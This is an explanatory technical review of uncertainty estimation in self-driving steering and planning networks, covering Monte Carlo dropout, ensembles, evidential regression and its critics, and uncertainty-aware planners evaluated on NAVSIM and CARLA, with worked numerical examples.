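A network such as VTGNet learns from its errors on the training examples to predict a variance. Roads missing from the training data don't contribute to the loss, so the variance the network predicts on them depends entirely on what it learned from other roads.

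If the drivers in the recordings varied more in sharp bends than on straight roads, the network learns to predict a higher variance when the image contains a bend. On a straight road under fresh snow, the variance may then stay low because the image contains no bend, even though the training set had no snow. VTGNet's variance did increase on rainy night images, but its loss did not guarantee this.

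In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) fitted several networks to a simple curve. The networks' predicted variances differed little within the range of the training data and much more outside it, where the researchers expected no consistent result.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a known fault called feature collapse, in which the layers before the output layer convert an unfamiliar input into nearly the same features as a training example. No output layer can then detect that the input is unfamiliar.

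Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position* that a predicted variance includes the network's own systematic errors as well as aleatoric uncertainty. If human steering varies with a standard deviation of 1 and the network's mean is off by 2, the variance that best fits the data is 1² + 2² = 5. A model with the correct mean would remove 4 of those 5 units, so most of this variance is reducible error rather than aleatoric uncertainty.

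### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. During training, the software sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each step, so the network can't rely too heavily on any few of them. Engineers normally switch dropout off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. For every camera frame, the computer runs the network T times, each time with a new random selection of units, and collects the outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T. Their mean serves as the steering command and their variance as the uncertainty estimate:

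ȳ = (1/T) Σ ŷ_t

V = (1/T) Σ ŷ_t² − ȳ²

On a familiar road, five passes might give 9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 10.2 and 9.9, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.14. On an unfamiliar road, they might give −4, 12, 3, 21 and 8, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 8.4. The thinned-out networks all learned to fit the same recordings, so they agree on similar inputs, but training did not require them to agree on other inputs.

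The method has a Bayesian justification. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over all the weight settings that are plausible given the data. Computing that distribution exactly is infeasible for a large network, so each dropout pass serves as an approximate sample from it. The approximation is rough, and V depends on how many units the designers choose to drop as well as on the data.

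For networks that output probabilities, the usual measure is mutual information. In the form that Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) give in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, it is the total uncertainty minus the aleatoric part. If p_t is the distribution from pass t and H is its entropy, a measure of spread, then for T passes

I = H( (1/T) Σ p_t ) − (1/T) Σ H(p_t)

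Suppose that at a fork, every pass gives left and right a probability of 50% each. The averaged distribution and each single pass have the same entropy, 0.69 nats, so I is zero. Every pass makes the same prediction, and the uncertainty comes from the ambiguous road. Now suppose half the passes give left 99% and the other half give right 99%. The average is still 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, but each pass has an entropy of only 0.06, so I is 0.64 and almost all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

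### Spatial dropout in a steering network

Ordinary dropout works poorly in the early layers of an image network. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place in the image. Neighbouring units in the grid respond to nearly the same pixels, so dropping one removes little information.

In *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018) dropped whole feature maps instead. If one filter responds to lane edges, for example, a pass may lose that response across the entire image. Their network took one front-camera image and returned one curvature, as PilotNet did. They trained it with squared error on more than seven hours of driving in varied weather. Each pass kept each feature map with 90% probability and each unit in the later, fully connected layers with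 50% probability.

Spatial dropout reached a low training loss faster than element-wise dropout. To compare the uncertainty estimates, the researchers divided the steering error by the predicted variance, which penalises confident errors. The average ratio was 1.74 with spatial dropout and 2.67 with element-wise dropout. A network can lower this ratio by inflating its variance, so it is weaker evidence than a calibration test. The variance also rose in sharper turns, which were rarer in the recordings. This fits epistemic uncertainty, although sharp turns are also harder to steer consistently.

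They also proposed a controller that blends the network's command with the driver's:

command = (1 − κV) × network + κV × human

where κ is a constant that the designers tune to suit the dropout rate. If κV is 0.25, the network asks for a curvature of 10 and the driver for 2, the car follows 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. The paper contains no driving test of this controller.

### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of complete networks, usually between five and ten of them. As *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the standard recipe, all the members have the same architecture and training data, and differ only in the random numbers that set their starting weights and shuffle the training examples. The ensemble's answer is the average of its members' answers. If each member predicts a mean and a variance, the total splits into two parts:

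total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The first part is the aleatoric estimate and the second the epistemic one.

An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. Jiménez and colleagues trained ten networks on an artificial curve with a section that was hard to learn but had almost no noise. The members made similar mistakes there, so the epistemic estimate stayed low, while the aleatoric estimate rose to account for the error.

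The networks in an ensemble also share one set of recordings, so the spread of their answers misses some of the uncertainty. A different month of driving would have produced different networks. To measure this effect, the researchers drew 20 new datasets from the same artificial source and trained ten networks on each. The answers varied more than the ordinary ensemble's spread implied. The other methods the researchers tried, including dropout, also underestimated the uncertainty.

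Averaging the predictions of several networks doesn't always improve accuracy. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports that ensembles of five networks did well on large molecular datasets. On the smallest dataset, which had 272 training examples, their error was 69% higher than that of a single evidential network. Driving datasets are far larger, but they may contain similarly few examples of rare situations.

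### Evidential regression

Evidential regression, which Amini and colleagues introduced, aims to produce both kinds of uncertainty in one pass. An ordinary probabilistic network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the steering value. An evidential network treats μ and σ² as unknown quantities and outputs a distribution over them, which takes four numbers: γ, ν, α and β. The distribution is the Normal-Inverse-Gamma, which has two stages:

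σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

μ ~ N(γ, σ²/ν)

The first line is a distribution over the steering noise, and the second is a distribution over the steering's centre, given that noise. To keep the values valid, the last layer constrains ν and β to be positive and α to be greater than 1, while γ can be any number.

Statisticians interpret ν and α as counts of imaginary measurements. A ν of 25 means that the network is as sure of the mean as if it had averaged 25 measurements of the right curvature in this exact situation. The formulas then follow from the distribution:

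- prediction = γ
- aleatoric variance = β/(α − 1)
- epistemic variance = β/(ν(α − 1))

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, just as the variance of an average is the variance of one measurement divided by the number of measurements.

The table applies the formulas to two invented inputs, a familiar bend and a road unlike the training data.

| | Familiar bend | Unfamiliar road |
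|---|---|---|
| γ | 10 | 10 |
| ν | 25 | 0.25 |
| α | 11 | 1.5 |
| β | 40 | 2 |
| Aleatoric variance | 40/10 = 4 | 2/0.5 = 4 |
| Epistemic variance | 4/25 = 0.16 | 4/0.25 = 16 |
| Epistemic standard deviation | 0.4 | 4 |

The steering command is the same on both roads, a turn with a 100 m radius. On the familiar bend, one epistemic standard deviation either way gives radii from 96 to 104 m. On the unfamiliar road, it gives radii from 71 to 167 m, a range wide enough that the car could easily end up in another lane.

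#### The training loss

The recordings contain only what the driver did, with no labels for ν, α or β. The first part of the loss therefore averages over every possible μ and σ². The result is a Student's t-distribution for the steering value y, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. It has its centre at γ, a squared width of β(1 + ν)/(να), and 2α degrees of freedom. The loss is the negative logarithm of its density:

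L_fit = ½ log(π/ν) − α log Ω + (α + ½) log((y − γ)²ν + Ω) + log(Γ(α)/Γ(α + ½))

where Ω = 2β(1 + ν) and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The second part penalises evidence for wrong answers:

L_penalty = |y − γ| × (2ν + α)

The total loss is L_fit + λ L_penalty. The designers choose the weight λ, and in the inventors' simplest test 0.01 worked well.

With that weight, if the human's curvature was 10.5, the network is off by only 0.5. The high-evidence numbers in the first column then give a loss of 1.63 + 0.31 = 1.94, slightly lower than the 1.97 + 0.01 = 1.98 from the low-evidence numbers in the second. If the human's curvature was 15, the network is off by 5, and the loss is 4.62 + 3.05 = 7.67 with high evidence but only 3.57 + 0.10 = 3.67 with low evidence. Training therefore lowers the evidence for the kinds of input on which the network makes large errors.

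The penalty applies only to training examples. If the recordings contain no snow, for example, no term in the loss trains the network to output low evidence on snowy roads. Whether it outputs low evidence on an unfamiliar road therefore depends on how it generalises.

The fork in the road remains a problem as well, because the t-distribution has a single peak and γ ends up between the branches.

#### First results

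Amini and colleagues tested the method on a network that estimates depth at every pixel of a photo, trained on more than 27,000 indoor images. On indoor test images, its calibration error was 0.033, compared with 0.048 for ensembles and 0.126 for dropout. When the network was shown outdoor driving scenes, its uncertainty clearly increased. This was an easy test because outdoor scenes look very different from indoor ones. A driving network more often has to detect that a street differs from its training streets in a few important details.

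### Novelty detection by rebuilding the image

A network can also check for unfamiliar images without estimating uncertainty about steering. *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2018) describes a steering network that compresses each camera image and then tries to rebuild it. If the rebuilt image matches the original poorly, the original was probably unlike the training images.

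The first half of the network, the encoder, reduces an image of 39,600 values to 25 latent variables. Each is a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation. One is the curvature, which the network learns from human driving. The other 24 have no labels, but some turned out to correspond to visible properties such as lane markings, weather and nearby vehicles. The second half, the decoder, turns a random sample of the 25 variables back into an image. The loss combines the squared steering error, the average pixel error and a term that keeps the latent variables close to a standard bell curve.

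To test a new frame, the computer runs the encoder once, draws 20 samples of the latent variables and decodes each of them. It then averages this ratio over all the pixels:

|actual brightness − mean rebuilt brightness| / standard deviation of the rebuilt brightness

If a pixel has a brightness of 200 and the rebuilt images average 120 there with a standard deviation of 10, the ratio of the difference to the standard deviation is 80/10, or 8. With a standard deviation of 40, the ratio is 2. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the weight of details that the network never rebuilds reliably, such as the distant horizon.

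A frame counted as novel if its score exceeded that of 95% of the training frames. A network trained on daytime driving flagged 97% of night frames and 100% of frames from a camera whose white balance had failed. This threshold also flags 5% of the training frames, or an average of 1.5 false alarms per second at 30 frames per second. A working system would have to wait for several flagged frames in a row or use a higher threshold.

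The score measures how unusual the picture is, not how badly the car will steer. Odd buildings beside a well-marked road could raise it, while a faded lane line that changes the correct path might barely raise it because so few pixels are affected. Adding the extra task also raised the steering loss on test data to 4.4, about 16% higher than the 3.8 of a similar network that only steered.

### Passes, memory and delay

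Amini and colleagues used nearly the same network for all three methods in the distance-estimation experiment, so its results allow a direct comparison of the computing resources each method needs. The last row describes the steering autoencoder, which is a different network.

| Method | Passes per image | Stored parameters | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential regression | 1 | 7.8 million | 3 ms |
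| Dropout | 5 | 7.8 million | 31 ms |
| Dropout | 50 | 7.8 million | 107 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 5 | 39 million | 10 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 50 | 392 million | 112 ms |
| Autoencoder novelty check | 1 encoder, 20 decoder | Encoder plus a mirror-image decoder | Real time, no figure given |

At four bytes per parameter, the single network takes up 31 MB, the ensemble of five takes up 157 MB, and the ensemble of 50 takes up about 1.6 GB. Dropout avoids the extra memory because it reuses one set of weights.

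A camera that delivers 30 frames per second leaves 33 ms to process each frame. By these timings, five dropout passes just fit within that limit, but ten take 37 ms and exceed it. An ensemble of ten networks fits, at 19 ms. At 15 m/s, a car travels 1.6 m during 50 dropout passes and less than 5 cm during the single evidential pass.

The researchers ran the passes in parallel on an NVIDIA Volta V100 graphics processor, not a car's computer, so the figures are better for ranking the methods than for predicting delay in a car. Dropout's large speed disadvantage against ensembles may also be specific to this network, since the two took about the same time on small benchmark problems. Amini and colleagues report that the much simpler spatial-dropout steering network ran in real time on the Prius's NVIDIA Drive PX2 computer, but they do not give the number of passes.

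### The case against evidential regression

The speed is only useful if the outputs measure uncertainty correctly. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) showed that the training loss doesn't determine all four outputs. The t-distribution depends on β and ν only through the combination β(1 + ν)/ν, so the network can change both without changing its fit to the data.

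The familiar bend in the earlier table, which had ν = 25 and β = 40, shows the effect. If ν changes to 0.25 and β to 8.32 while γ and α stay the same, the t-distribution does not change, so L_fit is the same for every possible human command. But the aleatoric variance falls from 4 to 0.83 and the epistemic variance rises from 0.16 to 3.33, while their sum stays at 4.16. The data therefore determine the total variance but not how it is split between the two kinds of uncertainty.

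The penalty doesn't split the uncertainty correctly. It always favours less evidence, so for the same total uncertainty, the loss is lower when ν is closer to zero, however much data the network has had. If training reached the true minimum, the network would label nearly all of the uncertainty epistemic, even on the most familiar road.

Meinert and colleagues found that the method works in practice because training stops long before that point. The penalty lowers ν in proportion to the current error, so ν stays fairly high for inputs the network learns quickly, since their error soon shrinks, and ends up low for inputs it learns slowly. The epistemic estimate therefore largely reflects how fast the network learned each kind of input, which often correlates with how much data there was but is not a direct measure of it.

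Their experiments support this account. They trained 50 evidential networks on an artificial curve whose noise had a constant standard deviation of 3, but the aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7. In the distance-estimation task, the supposedly epistemic estimate was almost identical to the width of the t-distribution, which ought to reflect mainly aleatoric uncertainty. They suggested measuring aleatoric uncertainty by that width and epistemic uncertainty by 1/√ν, but said this doesn't solve the underlying problem.

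Jürgens and colleagues extended the criticism to a wide range of evidential methods. They showed that the penalty weight λ in effect sets a budget for the total epistemic uncertainty across the training examples. The network can distribute this budget, but its size depends on the designers' choice of λ, not on the amount of data. An epistemic standard deviation of 4 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a rule such as "hand over above 4" would need resetting whenever λ changed.

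In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) found a related fault in evidential classifiers. Training pulls the output towards a target that doesn't depend on the number of examples, so the epistemic uncertainty estimate never falls to zero, even with unlimited data. They concluded that these methods work as novelty detectors, and that adding a distribution over models makes the estimates more faithful but takes more computation.

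### Replies and newer tests

The method's inventors, Amini and colleagues, agreed in a published reply to their reviewers that nothing guarantees high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, but argued that their experiments showed it rising there. Among the method's critics, both Meinert and colleagues and Jürgens and colleagues accept that evidential networks can provide a useful ranking of inputs by uncertainty. A correct ranking is enough if the car's only response to high uncertainty is to alert the driver.

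Some later work repairs the training. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) adds a loss term to fix a separate fault, in which the training signal fades to zero for inputs with very high uncertainty, so the network can't learn from them. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports more accurate predictions and more reliable uncertainty estimates on several tasks, none of them driving. Other work keeps the method as a rule of thumb. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), on web search, accepts the mathematical criticism and relies on stopping training early and on a term that rewards spread-out distributions. None of these methods recovers the split between the two kinds of uncertainty from the data.

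Epistemic estimates are difficult to test directly because nobody knows the right value on real data. Wizgall and colleagues therefore took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the answers from known random functions with known noise, so they could calculate how uncertain a learner should be at every point. They compared 17 methods on 312 tasks, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if a method orders the inputs perfectly by uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, the scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. The evidential network was one of the two worst methods for both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. This result is more serious than the earlier criticism because it concerns the ranking of inputs, which even the critics had considered usable. However, the tests used tables of numbers and small networks, so the results may not apply to camera images.

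Another experiment tested whether networks trained on white wines gave higher epistemic uncertainty for red ones. The score was the chance that a random red wine got a higher value than a random white one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ensemble scored 0.97, dropout 0.94 and the evidential network 0.48, last of the 17. A simple measure of distance from the training data, which uses no network, scored 0.98.

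Then the researchers selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data and differed only in how their properties combined. Even the best method, the ensemble, was weak at detecting the unfamiliar combinations, scoring 0.67. The evidential network came fourth with 0.57, and dropout fell to 0.53. Unfamiliar combinations are probably common in driving, for example ordinary lane markings and ordinary cones in an arrangement absent from the training set.

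The same study tested spectral normalisation as a remedy for feature collapse. This constraint on the weights helps keep different inputs distinct as they pass through the layers. It improved the rank correlation by about 0.1 for methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, but made no difference to dropout or ensembles.

Calibration is also uneven. In the molecule tests, the evidential network's 90% intervals contained between 41% and 81% of the true values on the datasets with smooth patterns. Jiménez and colleagues found that every method they examined missed part of the epistemic uncertainty, so they advise users in safety-critical work to treat any such estimate as a lower bound and to combine several methods.

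## How do recent planners use uncertainty when choosing a path?

Many planners from 2025 and 2026 propose several trajectories and use a scorer to pick the one the car will follow. The network first converts the camera images into a bird's-eye view, which it uses to draw a live map of lane lines and kerbs and to locate other road users. It then generates the candidate trajectories. Designers have added uncertainty estimates to the map, the positions of other vehicles, the car's short-term goal and the candidates themselves.

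The scorer matters as much as the candidate trajectories it ranks. Guan and colleagues note that a distribution over plans is useful only if it ranks safe trajectories above unsafe ones. In experiments with six planners, *DriveTTO* (2026) found that enlarging the candidate pool improved the best trajectory available but worsened the one a single scorer chose. A bigger pool also contains more bad plans that an imperfect scorer might overrate.

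### How an error in the live map reaches the plan

The live map is a set of lines, each a chain of points. A planner such as VAD uses the map to predict where other vehicles will go, then plans the car's own path from the map and those predictions. A misplaced kerb can therefore affect the plan both directly and through the predictions.

Suppose the map places the inside kerb of a sharp right-hand bend 0.8 m too far right. The planned path may cut the corner by that much, and the predicted path of the car ahead may also be wrong. An ordinary map contains only coordinates, so the planner gets the same kind of numbers for a kerb in plain view as for one the network estimated through rain.

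Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *UncAD*, found that VAD's planned positions were off by an average of 0.87 m in turns and 0.70 m on straight roads, with collision rates of 0.29% and 0.21%. They attribute the difference to errors in the map, although turns are also harder for other reasons, such as the different lines that people take through a bend.

### A width for every map point

UncAD gives each map point a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. If the network predicts a coordinate μ with a width b, and the true coordinate is p, the training loss is

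log(2b) + |p − μ| / b

As with VTGNet's variance, the network does best when the width matches its typical error.

A small network turns the widths into features and merges them with the map features, so the widths can influence both the predicted paths of other vehicles and the car's own candidate paths. The widths also affect the final choice, because the software sets a candidate's score to zero if the path would probably hit something or runs where a road boundary might be.

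To check whether a trajectory might meet a road boundary, the software applies a formula similar to the training loss to each of the trajectory's points. A low value means that the boundary could plausibly be there. For example, along one coordinate, a path 2 m from the predicted kerb gets a value of 9.1 if the uncertainty in the kerb's position has a width of 0.2 m, and 2.4 if the width is 2 m. With a threshold of 3, the software would accept the path beside the well-located kerb and reject the other.

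If the software uses the loss formula unchanged, the rule can accept a path even when the kerb could be almost anywhere. With a width of 10 m, the value rises again to 3.2 and the path passes, because the distribution is so spread out that no single place has a high density. Whether this matters in practice depends on the threshold and on how large the predicted widths get.

Yang and colleagues tested UncAD in open loop on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. Adding UncAD to VAD reduced the average trajectory error from 0.72 m to 0.62 m and the collision rate from 0.23% to 0.17%. The drivable area conflict rate, the share of planned time steps at which a corner of the car is off the road, fell from 1.39% to 0.80%. UncAD made the network only 1.9% larger. On SparseDrive, a stronger baseline, the collision rate fell from 0.10% to 0.07% and the conflict rate from 1.06% to 0.88%,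 while the trajectory error hardly changed.

The results of the ablation, which added one component at a time to VAD, are more mixed. Learning the widths cut the conflict rate to 1.01% but raised the collision rate slightly, to 0.25%. Feeding the widths into prediction and planning lowered the collision rate to 0.19%, but this step also introduced multiple candidates, which may explain part of the improvement.

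Selecting by collision risk alone left the conflict rate at 1.06%, and the full selection rule reduced it to 0.80%. This is the best evidence that using uncertainty helps. However, some of the improvement may come from the full rule also checking the distance to the map's boundaries, since the collision-only version checked only for other road users.

UncAD treats the errors at different points as independent. But when a network misjudges the distance to a lane line, the whole line tends to shift. If 20 points on a line have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, their average error has a standard deviation of only 0.5/√20 = 0.11 m. Under this assumption, a half-metre shift of the entire line is nearly impossible.

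Research on predicting the paths of other vehicles has begun to fix this. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) replaces the separate widths with covariances, which record how errors vary together. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) models how errors at different points on the same line are related. *MapDiffusion* (2025) instead generates several complete maps from the same images and measures how much they differ. The variation is high in areas the cameras can't see.

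### Moving road users and a gate on the past

*UniUncer* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the Laplace widths to moving road users. Its network describes each vehicle by its four corners and centre, with a width in both directions for every point. In the paper's example images, the widths are larger on the far side of a vehicle, which the cameras can't see.

UniUncer also has a gate that controls how much the planner relies on the past. From the current scene's features, including the widths, the gate computes numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies past inputs by them. If the car's speed half a second ago was 10 m/s and the gate's value is 0.3, the planner receives 3. No rule makes the gate close when uncertainty is high. The network learns from the training data when the past is useful, and in one complex scene the gate let through more of it than in a simple one. (Gates for damaged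 sensors work differently, by weighing one sensor against another.)

Adding UniUncer to SparseDrive lowered the average trajectory error on nuScenes from 0.61 m to 0.57 m, or 7%, and the collision rate from 0.08% to 0.07%. It also slowed the system from 6.6 to 6.1 frames per second on a desktop graphics card.

The ablation shows that a path closer to the human driver's isn't necessarily safer. Map widths alone changed neither the trajectory error nor the collision rate. Widths for road users alone cut the error to 0.57 m but raised the collision rate to 0.11%. Using both gave 0.56 m and 0.09%, and the collision rate fell below the baseline's only with the gate. These rates are so low that a handful of scenes could account for the differences.

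### How NAVSIM scores a plan

Most of the other results come from NAVSIM, which uses recorded scenes and simulates what would happen if the car followed its plan for four seconds. In version 1, the source of the scores in the 80s quoted earlier for UniAD and VADv2, the other vehicles simply repeat their recorded movements. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced version 2, in which simulated vehicles react to the car. Its score, called EPDMS, has this form:

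score = C × A × D × L × (5P + 5T + 2K + 2H + 2E) / 16

The factors in front are penalties for at-fault collisions (C), leaving the drivable area (A), driving in the wrong direction (D) and running red lights (L). Each equals 1 if the plan complies. The terms in the bracket measure progress (P), a safe time to collision (T), lane keeping (K) and two aspects of comfort (H and E). A plan that incurs no penalties, has a progress score of 0.8 and fails only on lane keeping gets (4 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2)/16 = 0.81. If it also leaves the drivable area, it gets zero. The benchmark waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene.

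The official test set, navhard, has two stages. The planner first receives a real recorded scene, then about a dozen rendered scenes that show what the cameras might see four seconds later from slightly different positions. Scenes that start close to where the first plan ended count most. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the weight as proportional to exp(−d²/0.2), where d is the distance in metres between that point and the start of the scene.

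Suppose a planner scores 0.8 in the first stage, and two follow-up scenes start 0.2 m and 0.7 m from the end of its plan, with weights of 0.90 and 0.10. If the planner scores 0.5 in the nearer scene and 0.9 in the other, its second-stage score is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.54. The combined score is 0.8 × 0.54 = 0.43, usually written as 43.

NAVSIM v2 is only partly closed-loop because it uses only images rendered in advance. The first plan changes how much each follow-up scene counts, but not what the scene contains, and the car follows each four-second plan without new sensor data. *Driving on Memory* (2026) explains that a fully closed-loop benchmark, such as the CARLA-based Bench2Drive, supplies new sensor data after every planning step.

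Cao and colleagues compared the scores of 83 planners with their results in a closed-loop simulator. The two-stage score explained about 80% of the variation in those results, and the best single-stage score about 70%. The comparison doesn't show how well the score predicts driving on real roads, because the planners received exact object positions instead of camera images and their results came from another simulator.

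### Results on navhard

Gao and colleagues added UniUncer to DiffusionDrive, a diffusion planner, and its navhard score rose by 10.8%, from 25.9 to 28.7. On the public leaderboard in March 2026, continuing at constant velocity scored 11.4 and the best learned planner scored 54.5.

This version of UniUncer didn't estimate map uncertainty because NAVSIM lacks the map labels it needs. Adding widths for road users raised the score to 26.7, and the gate added the remaining 2.0 points. In DiffusionDrive, the gate acts on the car's own past speed, acceleration and route commands. The researchers didn't test a gate without uncertainty estimates, so part of the gain may come from relying less on past motion. VAD had followed past motion even when its camera images were blank.

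The first-stage score fell slightly, from 65.5 to 64.1, while the second-stage score rose from 39.6 to 43.4. Gao and colleagues suggest that uncertainty helps the planner handle flaws in the rendered images, which can cause perception errors. A test by Cao and colleagues makes this explanation less likely. When they replaced real first-stage images with rendered ones, another planner's score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. The same planner scored 44.2 in the second stage, where the car starts from unusual positions. Recovering from an unfamiliar position therefore seems harder than coping with rendered images, at least for that planner.

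*Mimir* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates uncertainty for a single point, the car's goal four seconds ahead, as the width of a Laplace distribution. Its network picks a goal from 8,192 fixed options, adjusts the goal's position and predicts the width. It then converts the width into a confidence weight, which scales the features at the goal before they reach a diffusion planner. Without this weighting, a badly placed goal would pull the whole trajectory towards it.

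Mimir scored 34.6 on navhard, compared with 28.9 for DiffusionDrive. Adding a goal without uncertainty raised the score to 31.1, and adding a Laplace width raised it to 33.3. A Gaussian width made training unstable and left the score at 31.1, so predicting a width was not enough to improve it. Xing and colleagues think the Gaussian's squared penalty is too sensitive to large errors.

The last 1.3 points came from a shortcut meant to save time. It extrapolates the goal from the previous frame and moves it back if it falls off the road. If an approximation can raise the score this much, a difference of about a point between two methods is hard to interpret.

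Comparing scores between papers is even riskier. DiffusionDrive scored 28.9 in Xing and colleagues' experiments, which used a larger image network, and 25.9 in Gao and colleagues'. The baseline in one paper was slightly better than the uncertainty-aware version in the other.

### A score for every patch of road

If the network misses a kerb altogether, there is no map point to attach a width to, whichever distribution is used. *SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates uncertainty over the entire bird's-eye view. For each small patch of ground, its camera-only network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the raw score of every class, such as road or walkway. The software generates several sets of scores by adding random noise to the means, scaled by the standard deviations. It then converts each set into probabilities and averages them.

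Suppose the drivable class leads its only rival by 4 points, which corresponds to a probability of 98%. If the noise in that lead has a standard deviation of 4, the average probability falls to about 82%. The network then turns the probability p into a safety score:

S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

H is the entropy of p, which is 0 when p is 0% or 100% and 1 when p is 50%. The safety score is 0.92 for the patch at 98% and 0.60 for the one at 82%. Each candidate trajectory gets the lowest score along its path, so one doubtful patch makes the planner less likely to choose it. The software discards any trajectory that crosses ground it classes as non-drivable.

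Because H depends only on p, a patch with a higher drivable probability always has a higher safety score, with or without the entropy step. The step only changes how much weight the map gets relative to the planner's own preference among the candidates. It can't distinguish a patch that is truly ambiguous from one the network has learned little about.

Ryu and colleagues used DiffusionDrive's planning module in SUPER-AD and tested the system on a subset of difficult and safety-critical NAVSIM scenes. SUPER-AD scored 69.7 with cameras alone, while the original DiffusionDrive scored 66.2 with cameras and LiDAR. On the full test set, the difference was only 0.3 points.

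The drivable-area map accounted for most of the improvement, raising the camera-only network's score from 59.7 to 66.6 without uncertainty. Adding uncertainty raised it to 69.2, and a training term that encourages the car to follow its lane added the last half point. Using a vector map with uncertainty instead gave 59.0, slightly below the camera-only network's original score.

These figures use the version 2 formula on single scenes, without the second stage, a practice that Cao and colleagues discourage. The figures therefore aren't comparable with the navhard scores of UniUncer and Mimir.

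*UnsDrive* (2026), a planner for unstructured scenes, estimates blocked ground and unknown ground separately. It subtracts a penalty for each from a candidate path's score, so the designers can penalize a visible obstacle more heavily than an area the sensors can't make out.

### Sampling 128 plans

A diffusion planner can also produce uncertainty estimates from the variety of its own trajectories. Training takes a recorded trajectory τ⁰ and mixes it with random noise ε:

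τᵏ = √a × τ⁰ + √(1 − a) × ε

where a is close to 1 for light noise and close to 0 for heavy noise. The network learns to recover the clean trajectory from the noisy one and the sensor data. Planning starts from pure noise, and a different random start can lead to a different trajectory, for example waiting at a junction instead of going.

*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) presents EnDfuser, a planner that generates 128 trajectories for every frame. It takes its camera and LiDAR processing from TransFuser++, an established CARLA driving network, and needs two denoising steps. On a desktop graphics card, it ran at 29.0 frames per second with 128 trajectories and 29.8 with one, compared with 33.3 for TransFuser++.

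Each trajectory covers two seconds. The software calculates the speed each one implies and uses the variance of those speeds to measure uncertainty. If 96 trajectories continue at 8 m/s and 32 stop, the variance is 12. An optional safety rule brakes the car whenever the variance exceeds a threshold. The best thresholds were between 0.3 and 0.4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.6 m/s.

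On the LAV benchmark, which uses two CARLA towns that were not in the training data, the rule raised EnDfuser's driving score by 1.7% and prevented 0.05 vehicle collisions per kilometre. On Longest6, which has longer routes and denser traffic, collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the driving score didn't improve because the car braked so often that more drives timed out. EnDfuser also scored lower than TransFuser++ on Longest6. Wintel and colleagues trained each version three times and tested every model nine times, which makes a small effect more credible. But they chose the thresholds on the same benchmarks, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

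### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty

The table separates each planner's full gain from the part that its ablation ties to uncertainty.

| Planner and measure | Full gain over the baseline | Part tied to uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| UncAD on VAD, off-road rate | 0.59 percentage points | Up to 0.26 points from the selection rule; 0.38 from learning the widths, partly lost in the next step |
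| UniUncer on DiffusionDrive, navhard | 2.8 points | 0.8 from the widths, 2.0 from the gate |
| Mimir on DiffusionDrive, navhard | 5.7 points | 2.2 |
| SUPER-AD against DiffusionDrive, difficult NAVSIM scenes | 3.5 points | 2.6 |
| EnDfuser with and without braking rule, LAV | 1.7% | All of it |

### Which kind of uncertainty these planners estimate

These estimates are mainly aleatoric. UncAD, UniUncer and Mimir learn their widths from training errors, as VTGNet does, so the widths may stay small on unfamiliar roads. Gao and colleagues describe their estimate as aleatoric and leave epistemic uncertainty to future work. Ryu and colleagues call their estimate Bayesian, but they sample by adding noise to the class scores, not by changing the network's weights as Monte Carlo dropout does.

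Despite the name "ensemble diffusion", all 128 trajectories come from one network with one set of weights, so their spread doesn't measure the network's ignorance either. Drawing more samples estimates the learned distribution more accurately, but can't show whether the network learned the right one. On an unfamiliar road, all the samples might follow the same bad path. Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that EnDfuser can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

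In one example, the spread does capture uncertainty about the route. EnDfuser receives only the next point on its route, and when the planned path extends beyond that point, the samples split into different directions. The recordings contain several continuations, and the network has no input indicating which one applies. As at the fork in the road, more recordings wouldn't remove this uncertainty, but a longer route instruction would.

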